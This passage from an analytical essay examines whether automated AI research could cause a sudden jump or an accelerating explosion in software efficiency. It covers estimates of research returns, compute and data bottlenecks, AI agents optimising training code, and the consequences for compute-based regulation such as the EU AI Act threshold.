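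Linear programming fits Christiano's claim better. Its 43,500-fold gain built up over 15 years, and no single change of method brought more than an 11-fold gain on the airline model. The transformer falls in between. It was one invention, on a problem that many people cared about, and its estimated gain was 7-fold to 77-fold before larger training budgets raised it.

In these cases, a single change on a problem people cared about usually improved efficiency by a factor of tens rather than thousands. Three cases are too few to show how often exceptions occur, and Byrnes could answer that few people are trying to build the kind of AI he has in mind. If so, building it would be a neglected problem, and large gains are more likely on neglected problems.

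### A feedback loop without a breakthrough

Progress could be fast even without a breakthrough. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of human AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Each efficiency gain would let the same chips run more of these systems, which would speed up research, but each further gain would be harder to find.

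The balance between these two effects depends on a number called r, the returns to software research. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2ʳ. Doubling efficiency therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But research also goes twice as fast after each doubling, so the time needed changes by a factor of

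2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. With an r of 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly 1,000-fold gain, would take if the first took one month, as in Eth and Davidson's examples.

| r | Time compared with previous doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
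|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 11 hours | 2.7 months |

None of these would be a step change, because the gain would come from many separate improvements. But a thousandfold gain in six months might look much like a step change to a customer or a regulator.

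For any r above 1, the formula predicts infinite efficiency within a finite time (about nine months when r is 1.2). Since that is impossible, r must eventually fall as software approaches its limits. The model also assumes that ten researchers can do in one month what one can do in ten. Davidson and Houlden allow for wasted effort by multiplying the exponent by a number p. If p is 0.5, the factor for an r of 1.2 becomes 0.94 instead of 0.89, so progress still accelerates, but less sharply.

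### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the past by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collect these central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Area | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

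The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to AI, and it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is the weakest because it depends on the problem size chosen. Eth and Davidson divided the median yearly gain in Sherry and Thompson's survey, 28% for a problem size of one billion, by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. The same method gives an r of about 2 at a size of one million and about 0.9 at one thousand.

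Eth and Davidson adjust upward for improvements that these figures miss, such as better ways of using a trained model, and arrive at a rough range of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips.

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assume that automation would at first make software progress about eight times faster than in 2020–2024. Their simulations give roughly a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its largest uncertainty is how much efficiency remains to be gained. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett doubt such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms.

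Anson Ho points out in his Epoch AI newsletter that many estimates of r assume AI training became only three times more efficient each year. His own guess is tenfold, which would about double r. But he thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, because the same estimates leave out the growth in training compute.

### Would fixed chips be enough?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a fixed supply of chips could slow research no matter how many AI systems were working on it. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains also reduce the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

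A stronger objection is that some improvements, including the transformer, help more as training compute grows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing while T stays at 100, so even brilliant automated researchers could not increase capability further until someone built more chips.

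The effect is weaker in real AI training, but it could still stop an explosion. Forethought concedes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. An r of 1.2 would become 0.6, and each doubling would take 1.6 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times as long.

One reply is that developers found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If the supply of compute were fixed, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but there is little evidence of how much they would find.

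Christiano's proposed chess contest was meant to measure a similar effect. It would test how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old program running on an old computer, and how much the old program needs to compete with the new program running on a new computer. In his example, the new program might need only 1% of the old computer's power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new computer's power. Software would have improved 100-fold by the first test and 10,000-fold by the second. The second figure would be larger because programmers had adapted the new program to bigger machines.

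A reader who had run related tests estimated that about 70% of recent chess progress came from software. He based this on the program Stockfish, which gained about 700 Elo points over eight years at constant computing power, compared with 375 points he attributed to faster hardware. Another reader warned that matches between versions of the same program exaggerate its gains. The estimate also doesn't separate better software from software adapted to bigger computers, as the contest was meant to do.

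### Would data run out?

Much of the recent progress in AI came from better data, most of which people wrote or selected. Once AI systems are better than human experts, they will have no better human examples to copy. They will also invent techniques that no human has written about, whereas today's models learned about the transformer from a huge number of articles, tutorials and programs.

Forethought replied in September 2026 that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it. The amount of data doesn't have to grow, because software progress includes learning more from the same data. AI systems could make better examples by thinking for longer, and write their own teaching material for new techniques. This would take extra work, but Forethought expects it to slow every step about equally, so each step would still be shorter than the last.

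With an r of 1.2, the first three doublings might take 1, 0.89 and 0.79 months. If data problems made each take 50% longer, the times would be 1.5, 1.34 and 1.19 months, so progress would still accelerate. But if that slowdown factor of 1.5 grew by 12% with each doubling, the acceleration would disappear. Modest growth in the slowdown would therefore defeat Forethought's reply, and there is little evidence about whether it would grow.

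### What AI systems have improved so far

AI systems already improve software, including the software that trains AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, then tests the results and builds on the best ones. It made a matrix-multiplication kernel (a small, heavily used program on the chip) 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

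Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code run faster. The average speedup was about 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026.

| Result | Gain | Kind of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | 23% faster, 1% less training time | Performance engineering |
| AlphaEvolve's four-by-four matrix multiplication | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | New algorithm |
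| AlphaEvolve's work on the matrix-multiplication exponent (with researchers, 2026) | 0.00016 lower | Refinement of an existing method |
| OpenAI's matrix multiplication (2026) | Exponent cut from 2.371 to 2.25 | New algorithm, impractical so far |
| Anthropic's training-code task | 3-fold, then 52-fold | Mostly performance engineering |

The gains in this table come from performance engineering, while the new algorithms have saved little or no computation in practice. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup shows that its models have become much better at tuning code, but it doesn't mean a company could train its next model 52 times more cheaply. The speedup depends on how slow the original code was, and large training runs leave much less room for tuning.

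A harder test is to improve code that people have already optimised. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4% each. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours and cost $2,500. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would have cost nearly $900,000 in labour. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

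METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, which can quickly clear the low branches but may not be able to reach the higher ones.

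The agents may soon be able to do more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. In another Anthropic comparison, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

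### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress now feeds back strongly enough to keep accelerating without more chips or people. In the loop they describe, greater efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more research effort improves efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself only if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

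They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and put the first link at about 6.5, meaning a model gains 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They set the last link at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. For the product to exceed 1, the middle link must therefore be more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point of capability has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

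The measured effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR survey found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

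They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it appears to be getting stronger. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. But their conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still grew threefold, the last link would be 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold would then fall to about 7%, and Anthropic's 9% would exceed it, although METR's survey figures would not.

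The loop could also start strongly and then stall. AI agents are likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others, and the parts they can't improve would eventually make up most of the cost of training, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

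It may be hard to tell from the pace of progress alone whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) frames this question using a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that more than make up for the growing difficulty of research. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed faster progress, and progress could be fast for other reasons while the number was still below 1.

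### What a jump would do

A sudden gain would immediately benefit anyone who already owned chips, but the benefit would depend on whether running models took less computation or only training them did. If running a model took a thousandth of the computation, the same chips could run about 1,000 times as many copies, provided they had enough memory. If only training took a thousandth of the computation, a developer could use the same chips to train a model as good as one that used to need 1,000 times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model would have about 32 times as many parameters and use 32 times as much text. Each of its answers would take about 32 times as much computation, so the developer's chips could run fewer copies.

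Davidson and Houlden give a more dramatic example, in which software gains during an intelligence explosion add up to the equivalent of a million times more training compute. The same chips that had run 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, could then run 30 million far more capable ones at 120 times human speed. These numbers depend on one researcher's guess about how extra compute translates into ability, speed and number of copies.

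A jump would also weaken laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. After a thousandfold gain, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using 10²³, a hundredth of the threshold. Eth and Davidson therefore recommend that governments also monitor companies' research progress and test the most powerful models they use internally.

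One reply is that developers usually use efficiency gains to train larger models. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, even as each unit of it achieved more. If that growth continued after a jump in efficiency, the leading models would stay above the threshold and be more capable than before. The law would mainly fail to cover smaller developers, who could use the new method to match what the leaders had built a few years earlier. Ho warns that if leading models could help novices make biological weapons, novices might soon have enough compute to train such models themselves.

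Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold a thousandfold. But it would then also cover many models trained with older methods, which use as much compute as the new ones and can do much less.
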